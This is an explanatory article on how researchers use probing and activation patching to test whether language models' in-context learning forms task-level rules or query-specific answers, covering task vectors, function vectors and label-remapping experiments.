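# Whether in-context learning represents tasks or instances, and how causal interventions test it

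## The question and the basic experiment

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. In an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), a model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" continues with "Yellow" without being told that the words on the right are colours. Each worked input-output pair is a demonstration, and the final input, whose output the model must produce, is the query. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

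"Yellow" is correct, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer. The model may extract a rule from the demonstrations (give the usual colour of this thing) and hold it in a form that would work equally well for plums or bricks. Or it may have no general rule and only compare corn with apples and limes, then adapt the nearest example. Hendel and colleagues point out that the output could in principle be any function of the demonstrations and the query together, including a nearest-neighbour method. Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes these explanations, because both predict the same answers in most cases. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal states to find out whether they represent the task or particular instances of it.

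### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. A stack of layers works on it in turn, 32 of them in a small open model such as Pythia-2.8b, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the update at position $k$ and layer $l$ as

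$$z_k^l = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^l + m_k^l$$

The term $m$ comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only way information moves between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies some information from the residual stream at the current and earlier positions into the current one. Any of these internal vectors is called an "activation".

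No attention head can read from a later position, so the states at a demonstration's tokens cannot depend on the query, which comes afterwards. All the information the model needs for its answer must reach the last token, which in the prompts here is the arrow after the query. The model uses the final vector at that position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Changing the vector at the last token leaves all earlier positions unchanged, and *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) bases its experiments on this property.

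### Task-level and instance-level representations

Suppose that a prompt teaches country to capital and ends with the query France. A task-level representation is an internal state that specifies the rule and would yield the right output for any query: with Japan in place of France, the same state would lead to Tokyo. Hendel and colleagues give the idea an exact form. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model. Their claim is that

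$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector without regard to the query, and $f$ applies that vector to the query without going back to the demonstrations. Neither half is trivial, since attention gives the last token access to both $S$ and $x$ at every layer.

An instance-level representation is an internal state specific to particular items. The literature often conflates two kinds. An answer-level state holds the current query's answer, which is Paris in the example, so it changes with each new query and would be no use for Japan. A demonstration-level state holds the content of one demonstration, such as that Spain goes with Madrid. It can be located at the demonstration's own tokens, where the model forms it before the query appears. A state at those tokens is the same for every query, and later computation has to use it once the query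 arrives.

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025), a single-author preprint, contrasts category-level information with instance-level information, meaning specific input-output pairs such as the name Tim and basketball. To test for such pairs, Kim uses one prompt that links Tim to basketball and another that links Tim to tennis, then moves an internal state from the first run into the second to see whether the output becomes "basketball". It did in 62% of cases. But "basketball" is both the content of a demonstration and the answer to the current query, so the result doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of instance-level state.

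The distinction between task-level and demonstration-level states can also be unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the state at the last token is a weighted sum of the preceding demonstrations. The definition above classifies a state by what it does, so even a weighted sum of demonstrations counts as task-level if it yields the right output for any query.

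### Probing

The most direct way to look for a task in a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the activations at a chosen layer and position, and labels each saved vector, for instance with the task that its prompt illustrated. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector and tests it on held-out vectors. The model stays fixed throughout.

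Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of layer and token to identify which of 14 tasks was under way. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, but the classifiers could reliably identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt.

High probe accuracy needs careful interpretation, even as evidence of what a representation contains, because a flexible probe can memorise its training set. Belinkov describes a control in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference, called selectivity, tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones.

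A larger problem remains even with every such control. The probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which stays in the activations although no later computation uses it. In-context learning is prone to this problem because a country-to-capital prompt is full of city names and a country-to-language prompt is full of languages. A probe could tell the two apart by vocabulary alone, even if no state in the model specifies the rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means, chiefly causal intervention.

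### Patching

Patching is such an intervention. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run; other names for it are activation patching and interchange intervention. The prompt that supplies the activation is the source prompt, and the prompt whose run receives it is the target prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three passes through the model:

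1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation of interest.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and note its ordinary output.
3. Run the target prompt again, overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the ordinary one.

The third pass differs from the second in only one vector. If the output changes, later layers must have used information in that vector, which a probe cannot show.

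The meaning of the change depends on the choice of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" traces where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence traces where it stores the language of the text. Patching cannot locate anything the two prompts share, because it replaces that information with the same information. Patching between two prompts that teach the same task therefore cannot show where the model stores the task.

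The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Patching working information into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while patching faulty information into a working run tests whether the intact activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, a vector can be enough to trigger a task even though the model has other ways of performing it without the patch.

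Li and colleagues used both probing and patching on the same models, and the results differed. In the patching experiments, they copied token states from few-shot prompts into zero-shot prompts. Copying the state of the colon just before the answer restored performance on most tasks. Copying the states of other formatting tokens mostly did not, although probes could decode the task from them.

### A worked example

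Take the following pair of prompts, a constructed example.

> Source: Spain → Madrid, Egypt → Cairo, France →
>
> Target: Brazil → Portuguese, Iran → Persian, Japan →

Without intervention, the model completes the source prompt with "Paris" and the target prompt with "Japanese". The experimenter saves the residual stream at the source's last arrow after some middle layer and writes it over the vector at the target's last arrow, at the same layer. From that layer on, the last token carries a vector that the model computed from the capital demonstrations and the word France. The earlier positions still hold the target's language demonstrations and the word Japan, which attention heads in later layers can still read.

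The output depends on which rule the model applies and which country it applies the rule to. Each can come from the source or the target, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Output after patching | Rule applied | Country | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | language (target) | Japan (target) | The patch had no effect |
| Tokyo | capital (source) | Japan (target) | The task moved |
| Paris | capital (source) | France (source) | The answer moved |
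| French | language (target) | France (source) | The query moved |

The answer "Tokyo" indicates a task-level state. It appears in neither prompt and isn't the normal answer to either, so the model can reach it only by combining the source's rule with the target's country. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the same logic on number-like sequences that follow different transition probabilities. It compares the model with a predictor that infers the probabilities from one sequence and takes the current state from the other.

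An answer-level state would produce "Paris", but so would a patch that carried the capital rule and the name France separately, for later layers to combine. The table does not distinguish these cases, though in both the vector is specific to France. The answer "French" is easy to overlook. It would appear if the patch transferred only a neutral description of the source's test item and the receiving run then applied its own rule to it, a possibility Tao and colleagues raise in their own work.

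This experiment is a weaker test of a demonstration-level account. If later layers have to use the demonstrations when the model answers, the output should still be a language, because the patch leaves Portuguese and Persian in place. An output of "Japanese" is therefore compatible with that account but hardly supports it, since patching in a vector with no useful information would give the same result. A proper test has to intervene at the demonstrations' own tokens.

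The design works only if the four words differ. Singapore would be a poor query, since the country and its capital share a name. Variengien and Winsor built this kind of requirement into the datasets for their patching study, automatically checking that any question could apply to any text and that different questions about one text had different answers.

Their study is also the closest real match to the table. Many of its prompts contain a question about a short story, such as which city it takes place in, and the patch moves the last token's residual stream between prompts with different stories and questions. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 left the target's own answer unchanged ("Japanese"). At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's question from the target's story ("Tokyo"), as accurately as it answers unpatched questions. After layer 27, it gave the source's own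 answer ("Paris") with over 80% of the usual probability. Across 18 models, 98 of the 106 model-task combinations that they studied gave the "Tokyo" type of output at least 70% of its normal probability at the best layer. The parallel is limited because Variengien and Winsor did not measure the "French" outcome and because their tasks were questions stated in words rather than tasks taught by demonstrations.

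Some of this pattern follows from the architecture. Tao and colleagues leave out the final layer because swapping the last token's vector there amounts to swapping the output word. A swap at the end of the network is therefore almost certain to produce "Paris", and the accounts differ on the earlier layers.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, saw a similar order without patching. They gave country-to-capital demonstrations to a model that handles both images and text, then converted the last token's vector at each layer into the word it would produce if the model stopped there. The last token was a colon, and for roughly the first half of the layers the result was commonly "auf", a token that corresponds to the colon in this model. For the next 40% of layers it was a word that sums up the task, such as "headquarters", and in the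 last 10% it was a city such as Rome. Like a probe, this readout shows what information the vector contains but not whether the model uses it.

### Counting the outcomes

Researchers usually summarise a patching experiment by its flip rate, the share of trials in which patching changes the output to the one the hypothesis predicts. Tao and colleagues treat 70% as adequate support and 90% as very strong. A flip rate means little unless the prediction is also reported. For example, if every trial ends in "Paris", the flip rate is 100% for an answer-level hypothesis and zero for a task-level one.

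Measures that pool the outcomes cannot distinguish between them. In another of Kim's experiments, the source prompt pairs names with foods and the target prompt pairs names with sports. Kim measures the total probability of 50 food words and takes a rise as proof that the patch transferred the type of task. The total would also rise if the patch transferred one particular food, the source prompt's own answer.

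The same problem arises when the source and target prompts have the same correct answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports patching attention-head outputs from ten-demonstration prompts into one-demonstration prompts that follow the same abstract pattern. For the pattern ABA, this raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. The paper argues that simply copying the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, so the shortfall points to a computed rule. This is weak evidence on its own, because an imperfect copy would also fall short of 99%.

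### The positions

Hendel and colleagues defend the task-level view that the model compresses the demonstrations into a single query-independent state at the last token, called a "task vector". Work on "function vectors", which are built from the outputs of a few attention heads, also supports this view. Tao and colleagues take the answer-level view that the last token already holds an answer to the current query by the middle layers, and that the later layers only put it into the label words that the demonstrations use. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) takes the demonstration-level view that much of the information stays spread across the demonstrations, at their answer words. The results of Li and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues favour a mixed view, in which several of these representations coexist in one model at different layers and positions.

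## The case for a task-level representation

On the task-level view, the model compresses the demonstrations into one state that sets the rule, and later layers apply that rule to the query. Hendel and colleagues frame this idea in terms of statistical learning theory, where a learner chooses from a family of functions $h(x;\theta)$ that differ only in their parameters $\theta$. A linear classifier, for instance, computes $\theta \cdot x$, and training finds values of $\theta$ that fit the examples. The trained classifier can then label new inputs without the examples, whereas a nearest-neighbour method has to compare every new input with them. Hendel and colleagues claim that in-context learning resembles the classifier, with the demonstrations as the training set and a vector in the residual stream as $\theta$.

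For the France and Japan prompts of the previous section, the view predicts that a patch at a middle layer will produce "Tokyo", because the state after France specifies "give the capital", overrides the target's language demonstrations, and is applied to Japan by later layers. A source prompt ending in Peru should also produce "Tokyo", since the source query shouldn't matter. But a patch made before the model has formed the state should leave the answer as "Japanese", and one made after the later layers have applied the rule should transfer "Paris". "Paris" therefore counts against the view only at the layers where the task vector is supposed to be.

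### Separating learning from application

In an ordinary run, the layers that form the vector can attend to the query, and the layers that apply it can attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues prevented both. They ended the few-shot prompt with a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the residual stream at the arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the saved vector. The vector therefore could not contain information about the real query, and the later layers had no demonstrations to attend to. They also tried blocking attention to the query during extraction, but this worked poorly. The model may need some query to form a usable state, even if it doesn't matter which.

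They chose $L$ by trying different layers on a development set and keeping the most accurate. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, although the number of layers ranged from 28 to 60.

The experiment covered seven open models and 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms, letter manipulation and factual knowledge. With the patched vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. They reached 10–20% with only the query and the arrow. On the country-to-capital task, LLaMA 13B scored 17% without the vector or demonstrations, 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations. The vector came from a prompt with a different query, so a stored answer can't explain the 84%.

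The averages obscure large differences between tasks. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) converted capital letters to lower case every time with demonstrations but only 46% of the time with the vector. Pythia 2.8B translated English to Spanish with 76% accuracy with demonstrations and 26% with the vector. On some tasks, even a high score is hardly evidence that the vector conveys the task, because the model does nearly as well without it. LLaMA 30B returned the first item of a list 98% of the time with the vector and 96% without it.

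Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. The task-level view predicts this clustering, but the clustering is weaker evidence than the patching result because prompts for the same task also use similar kinds of words.

### When the vector and the demonstrations conflict

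The zero-shot test shows what the vector can do without demonstrations, but in normal use demonstrations are present, and the later layers might rely on them. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in a vector for another task that takes the same inputs. If the demonstrations show "next letter" and the vector comes from "to uppercase", then for the query "c" the model should output "d" without the patch and "C" with it.

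| Task A, in the prompt | Accuracy on A, no patch | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on B, after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.92 | To uppercase | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Present to past | 0.96 | Present to gerund | 0.95 |

These are "Tokyo" outcomes, in which the model applies the source's rule to the target's query even though the target's demonstrations illustrate a different one. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the demonstrations.

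The verb pair is the best evidence. None of the seven models produced a gerund from the query alone, so the 95% has to come from the patch. The list pair is less convincing. Without any demonstrations, the models already returned the first item in 30% to 96% of cases, so a patch that merely disrupted "last item" could restore some of that default behaviour. The table also gives only the accuracy on B. When "to uppercase" failed, in 23% of cases, the model may have followed the demonstrations or made an unrelated error, and the two would have different implications for the view. Three pairs of tasks are also a small sample, and later work found tasks for which a single vector is not enough.

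### Finding the attention heads that carry the task

The residual stream at the last token contains much besides information about the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that carry information about the task to that position. They first averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they next examined individual attention heads.

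Write $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues averaged this output over a set $P_t$ of ten-demonstration prompts that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then needed a similar run without the task, so they shuffled the labels. The capital demonstrations would become something like "Spain → Cairo, Egypt → Madrid". A shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ keeps the format and vocabulary but has no systematic link between inputs and outputs, which deals with much of the vocabulary problem that affects probes. The baseline is imperfect because a model can sometimes guess the task from wrong labels, and GPT-J still answered 39.1% of the shuffled prompts correctly.

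The causal indirect effect of a head is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when the head's average output from intact prompts replaces its output in the shuffled run:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde{p}$. If this probability is 0.20 in the ordinary shuffled run and 0.35 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15. Averaging these effects over each task's shuffled prompts, and then over all the tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect.

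Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by this number. In GPT-J they kept the top 10 of 448, because for most tasks extra heads brought little further improvement. In the much larger Llama 2 70B they kept 100. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the selected heads, the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{t}$$

The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. At the last token, they attend mainly to the output words of the demonstrations, which fits the idea that they collect information about the rule. Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This keeps the existing state, which a patch would replace.

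### Transfer to prompts without demonstrations

Across six tasks, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts. It raised Llama 2 70B's zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average of the whole last-token state at the same layer of GPT-J instead brought zero-shot accuracy to only 9.5%, so the selection of heads makes a large difference. On 34 other tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. All these percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

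The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J openings such as 'The word "x", means', added the antonym vector at each generation step, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. It did in 55.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% without the vector. For "When I think of x, I usually", the vector raised the rate from zero to 61.1%. With the English-to-French vector, the model continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". These prompts are not formatted as input-output pairs and contain no demonstrations, so the later layers have no examples to compare with the query. The experiment does not test whether vectors extracted from other prompt formats or from instructions would be the same.

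These additions test only sufficiency. Ablation tests whether the model needs the heads by disabling them and measuring how much performance drops. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads, which search the prompt for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If in-context learning depended mainly on induction heads, it could be a complex form of copying from the demonstrations. The study found little overlap between the two sets, although heads of each kind also scored fairly high on the measure for the other. Its ablations suggest that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads.

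### A rule or a list of likely answers

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the vector specifies a rule. Perhaps the country-to-capital vector only makes city names more likely, and the word Japan then makes Tokyo the most likely of them. Some evidence supports this. When Todd and colleagues converted the function vectors into words, the top five for country to capital were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and those for singular to plural were plural nouns. Hendel and colleagues had earlier found that the capital vector in LLaMA 13B gave "capital" and "cities" as well as Paris and Madrid.

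Todd and colleagues tested the sceptical reading by building substitute vectors. They optimised each substitute to match the distribution over words that a function vector decodes to, using either the top 100 words or the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. If only the decoded words mattered, the substitutes should have triggered the task on zero-shot prompts as well as the originals did.

| Task | Function vector | Match on top 100 words | Match on all words |
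|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the 100-word substitutes scored below 6%, so the most likely answers alone don't make a working vector. The exception is country to capital, where the sceptic may be partly right. The whole-vocabulary substitutes are harder to interpret. For English to French, they score almost as high as the original. But a vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so matching every word exactly would nearly reproduce the vector itself, including anything else it encodes.

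Antonyms provide a separate argument, which doesn't depend on decoding. Suppose that the vector worked by shifting one word's representation $e$ to that of its opposite. The same shift $v$ would have to work in both directions:

$$e(\text{big}) + v = e(\text{small}), \qquad e(\text{small}) + v = e(\text{big})$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so the shift would have to be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Yet a single antonym vector works in both directions, so the layers after it must do more than add it to the query. This fits the finding that function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added at late layers. A vector that simply promoted certain words should still work there, because the residual stream would carry it straight to the output.

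*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), an independent preprint, extends the vocabulary test to newer models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Nadaf computes a vector as the difference between average last-token states with and without demonstrations, adds it to a zero-shot prompt, and decodes it into words. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists, so a vector can trigger a task without visibly promoting its answers. However, all of Nadaf's prompt templates name the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector may only strengthen a rule that the target prompt already states.

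If function vectors specify rules, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues took tasks on lists of words and computed

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The result should make the model name the capital of the last country in a list. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted directly for that task and 32% for ten demonstrations. The same construction for translating the last word into French reached only 6%, compared with 45% for demonstrations. Some rules seem to have separable parts, but this doesn't hold in general.

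### How the demonstrations combine

None of this explains how several demonstrations become one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked with the function vector of a single prompt, the sum of the selected heads' outputs with no averaging across prompts. They masked attention so that the last token could read only the $i$-th demonstration and the query, and called the resulting vector $v_i$. They then fitted

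$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the sum explained on average at least 87.5% of the variance in the full vector, and adding it to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the full vector's effect. Each demonstration seems to supply its own estimate of the task, which the heads then pool.

The pooling depends on how clearly a demonstration identifies the rule. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous, for instance because they fitted both a change of letters and plain copying. The heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations, and this preference grew when the demonstrations could attend to each other. This is how a mechanism that extracts a rule should behave. But the result doesn't show that the pooled vector contains no information about the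 query, because the last token could attend to the query in every condition.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a small network in which the two steps are explicit. The network has two layers and predicts the next state $s_{n+1}$ in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. After enough training on a small set of chains, it computes

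$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as $\lambda$. Attention in the second layer averages these codes into $\varphi_n$, which identifies the chain, and an MLP combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state $s_n$ to give the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. Patching $\varphi$ taken from a sequence from chain B into a run on chain A made the network predict using B's transition probabilities.

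This circuit works only for chains the network has stored in its weights. With more than about 94 chains in training, the network first formed an induction head, which looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. That circuit has no compact task vector, and the estimates suggest it lasts indefinitely once training includes more than about 7,000 chains. The parallel with language models is speculative. Still, capitals, antonyms and translations are all mappings that a language model learned in training, so success with them may be weak evidence about rules that are new to it.

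### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Tasks with arbitrary tokens are a harder test, because the model can't rely on learned associations between the tokens. For example, the model may have to complete an ABA pattern, where the third token repeats the first, or an ABB pattern, where it repeats the second. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a three-stage circuit for such rules in Llama 3 70B. Symbol abstraction heads convert the tokens into variables such as A and B, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a token. According to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), transformers trained from scratch on the task also develop symbol abstraction heads.

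*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a 2026 workshop paper, patches the heads of this circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, patching raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. Because the source and target prompts had the same answer, these increases could reflect either a copied answer or a transferred rule.

One control separates the two explanations by using source prompts that follow the same rule as the target but share none of its tokens. A model that copied the source's answer would get the target wrong. The control covers only the symbolic induction heads. The table gives accuracy on ABA with one demonstration in the target prompt, and its random-heads column shows the effect of patching heads outside the circuit.

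| Model | No patch | Random heads | Induction heads, different tokens | Induction heads, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 9.0% | 54.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% | 82.5% |

Changing the tokens made no difference in Llama, as the task-level view predicts. The patch kept 69% of its effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The heads therefore transfer the rule in all three models, but in the two smaller ones they also transfer something specific to the source's tokens. For Gemma, the 54% is better evidence of a task-level state than the 88%, which includes the retrieval heads. Those heads handle particular tokens and raised accuracy to 67% when patched alone.

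The target's one demonstration already illustrates the rule here, so the patch might only reinforce it. Targets with no demonstrations rule this out. On these targets, Gemma followed ABA in 1% of cases without a patch and in 23% with induction-head outputs patched in from a source with different tokens. Llama's rate rose from 2.5% to 38.5%. Qwen's rose only from 0% to 1% on ABA, but from 2.5% to 26.5% on ABB.

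The same paper also tests the division between setting a rule and applying it. Adding a function vector, averaged over ABA prompts, to new zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of Gemma raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Disabling the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 13%, so the vector depends on later components to turn the rule into an answer. Disabling the symbolic induction heads reduced accuracy only to 65%, which suggests that the vector largely replaces their output. However, these results come from multiplying the vector by 25. At its original strength, accuracy was 2%, so it is unclear how much of the model's ordinary behaviour such a vector explains.

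## The case that the state holds the current query's answer

Language models can often classify text correctly even when the demonstrations use label words that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a prompt might mark pairs of sentences "cat" if the first implies the second and "dog" if it doesn't. Llama 3.1 70B labels new pairs this way with 95% accuracy, almost as well as when the labels are "true" and "false". According to Tao and colleagues, the model first works out an answer to the query in a form that doesn't depend on the label words (inference), then converts it into the demonstrations' label words (verbalization).

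Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, as before, and $S_\pi$ for the same demonstrations after a change of labels $\pi$, such as true to cat and false to dog. The first two hypotheses then amount to

$$T([S,x]) = V(I(S,x);S), \qquad I(S_\pi,x) = I(S,x)$$

The inference function $I$ builds a representation of the answer, and the verbalization function $V$ puts it into words. Under the second equation, inference does not depend on the wording of the labels. A third hypothesis is that the two functions occupy largely separate layers, and that these layers are roughly the same whatever the labels are. The output of $I$ is an answer-level state because it depends on $x$, whereas the task vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$ of Hendel and colleagues depends only on the demonstrations.

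A pilot study with probes suggested where in the model to look for the answer. Tao and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Gemma-7B, a 28-layer open model, to read the answer from the last token in true/false prompts. When applied to prompts with other labels, the probes worked well in layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last eight layers, which suggests that the model stores the answer first in a common format and later in a label-specific one. Probes can't show whether the model uses what they read, so the main experiment used patching.

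### The label-remapping experiment

The source prompt's demonstrations are labelled "true" and "false", and the target prompt's are labelled "cat" and "dog". The two prompts end in different queries. Suppose the model answers "true" to the source and "dog" to the target. The experimenter copies the last token's residual stream from the source run into the target run at one layer, then repeats this at every layer except the last. The output can combine either query's answer with either prompt's label words.

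| Output after patching | Answer | Label words | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | target | target | The patch had no visible effect |
| cat | source | target | The answer moved without its wording |
| true | source | source | The answer moved with its wording |
| false | target | source | The wording moved without the answer |

Tao and colleagues predict "cat". They kept only trials in which this prediction differs from the target's original output, because otherwise a patch with no effect would count as a success. The prediction is based on the source run's actual output, whether or not it is correct, so the test examines how the model reaches its answers rather than their accuracy.

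In the baseline, both prompts use "true" and "false", so differences in wording can't interfere when the patch should turn the target's "false" into "true". If patching a layer flips the answer about as often in remapped prompts as in the baseline, that layer works the same way under both sets of labels. If it flips the answer less often, the layer depends on the label words.

The experiment covered four open models and five datasets. MultiNLI, RTE and ANLI contain sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. IMDb contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AGNews contains news items on four topics. Tao and colleagues used 300 test examples per dataset (277 for RTE). They averaged the flip rates over three runs with different demonstrations, usually 16 per prompt. They ran ANLI only on the two larger models because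 the smaller ones did poorly with remapped labels. Besides cat/dog, the alternative labels for sentence pairs included yes/no, good/bad, foo/bar and black/white.

In Gemma-7B, patches at layers 1 to 17 had little effect, and the model mostly kept its original output, "dog". At layers 18 to 20, nearly all settings reached a flip rate of at least 70%, the threshold for adequate support, so the model usually output "cat". From layer 21 to layer 27, "true" gradually replaced "cat". In the baseline, where "true" is the predicted output, the effect persisted to layer 27. The drop in flip rate after layer 20 therefore comes from the change of label words.

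The other models followed the same sequence. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and the approximate range of layers in which patching produced the predicted "cat".

| Model | Layers in model | Accuracy, true/false | Accuracy, cat/dog | Layers giving the predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 88.9% | 70.2% | 18–20 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 84.2% | 69.1% | 15–19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 24–29 |
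| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 34–52 |

The ranges start at almost the same layer for every dataset. In Gemma-7B, the effect begins at layer 18 for sentence pairs, film reviews and news topics, though a few settings with low accuracy gave no clear range.

### What moved between the prompts

Both prompts demonstrate the same rule, that one label means "implied" and the other means "not implied". If the patched vector held only this rule, later layers would apply it to the target's query, and the output would still be "dog". For the output to be "cat", the vector must carry something specific to the source's query. In the capitals example, this corresponds to "Paris" rather than "Tokyo".

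The output word still depends on the target prompt, however. The same source state leads to "cat" in a cat/dog prompt and to "foo" in a foo/bar prompt. Since "cat" appears nowhere in the source prompt, later layers must get it from the target's demonstrations, which the patch leaves in place. The state at layers 18 to 20 would thus work with any pair of labels, but only for one query.

Patching can't locate a rule that both prompts share, so the lack of effect in layers 1 to 17 is not evidence against an earlier task vector. The results are evidence only against a vector that also fixes the label words. With such a vector, the patched model should have answered "false", but in these layers it mostly answered "dog".

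Flip rates also need to be compared with chance. A disrupted model that picked at random between "cat" and "dog" would give the predicted answer half the time, so 70% on a two-label task is a modest result. Chance is lower on the four-way AGNews task, but the results there are less clear. The source's own label words replaced the predicted outputs earlier, and with letters or digits as labels, Gemma 2 27B gave the predicted output at only one layer. Some outputs belonged to neither set of labels, such as "science" or "technology" when the source's label was "sci/tech". Tao and colleagues interpret these as cases where the answer transferred intact but the model failed to verbalize it. They also suggest that the answer's format is not wholly neutral, because it lies closer to words for the topic than to an arbitrary label such as "b".

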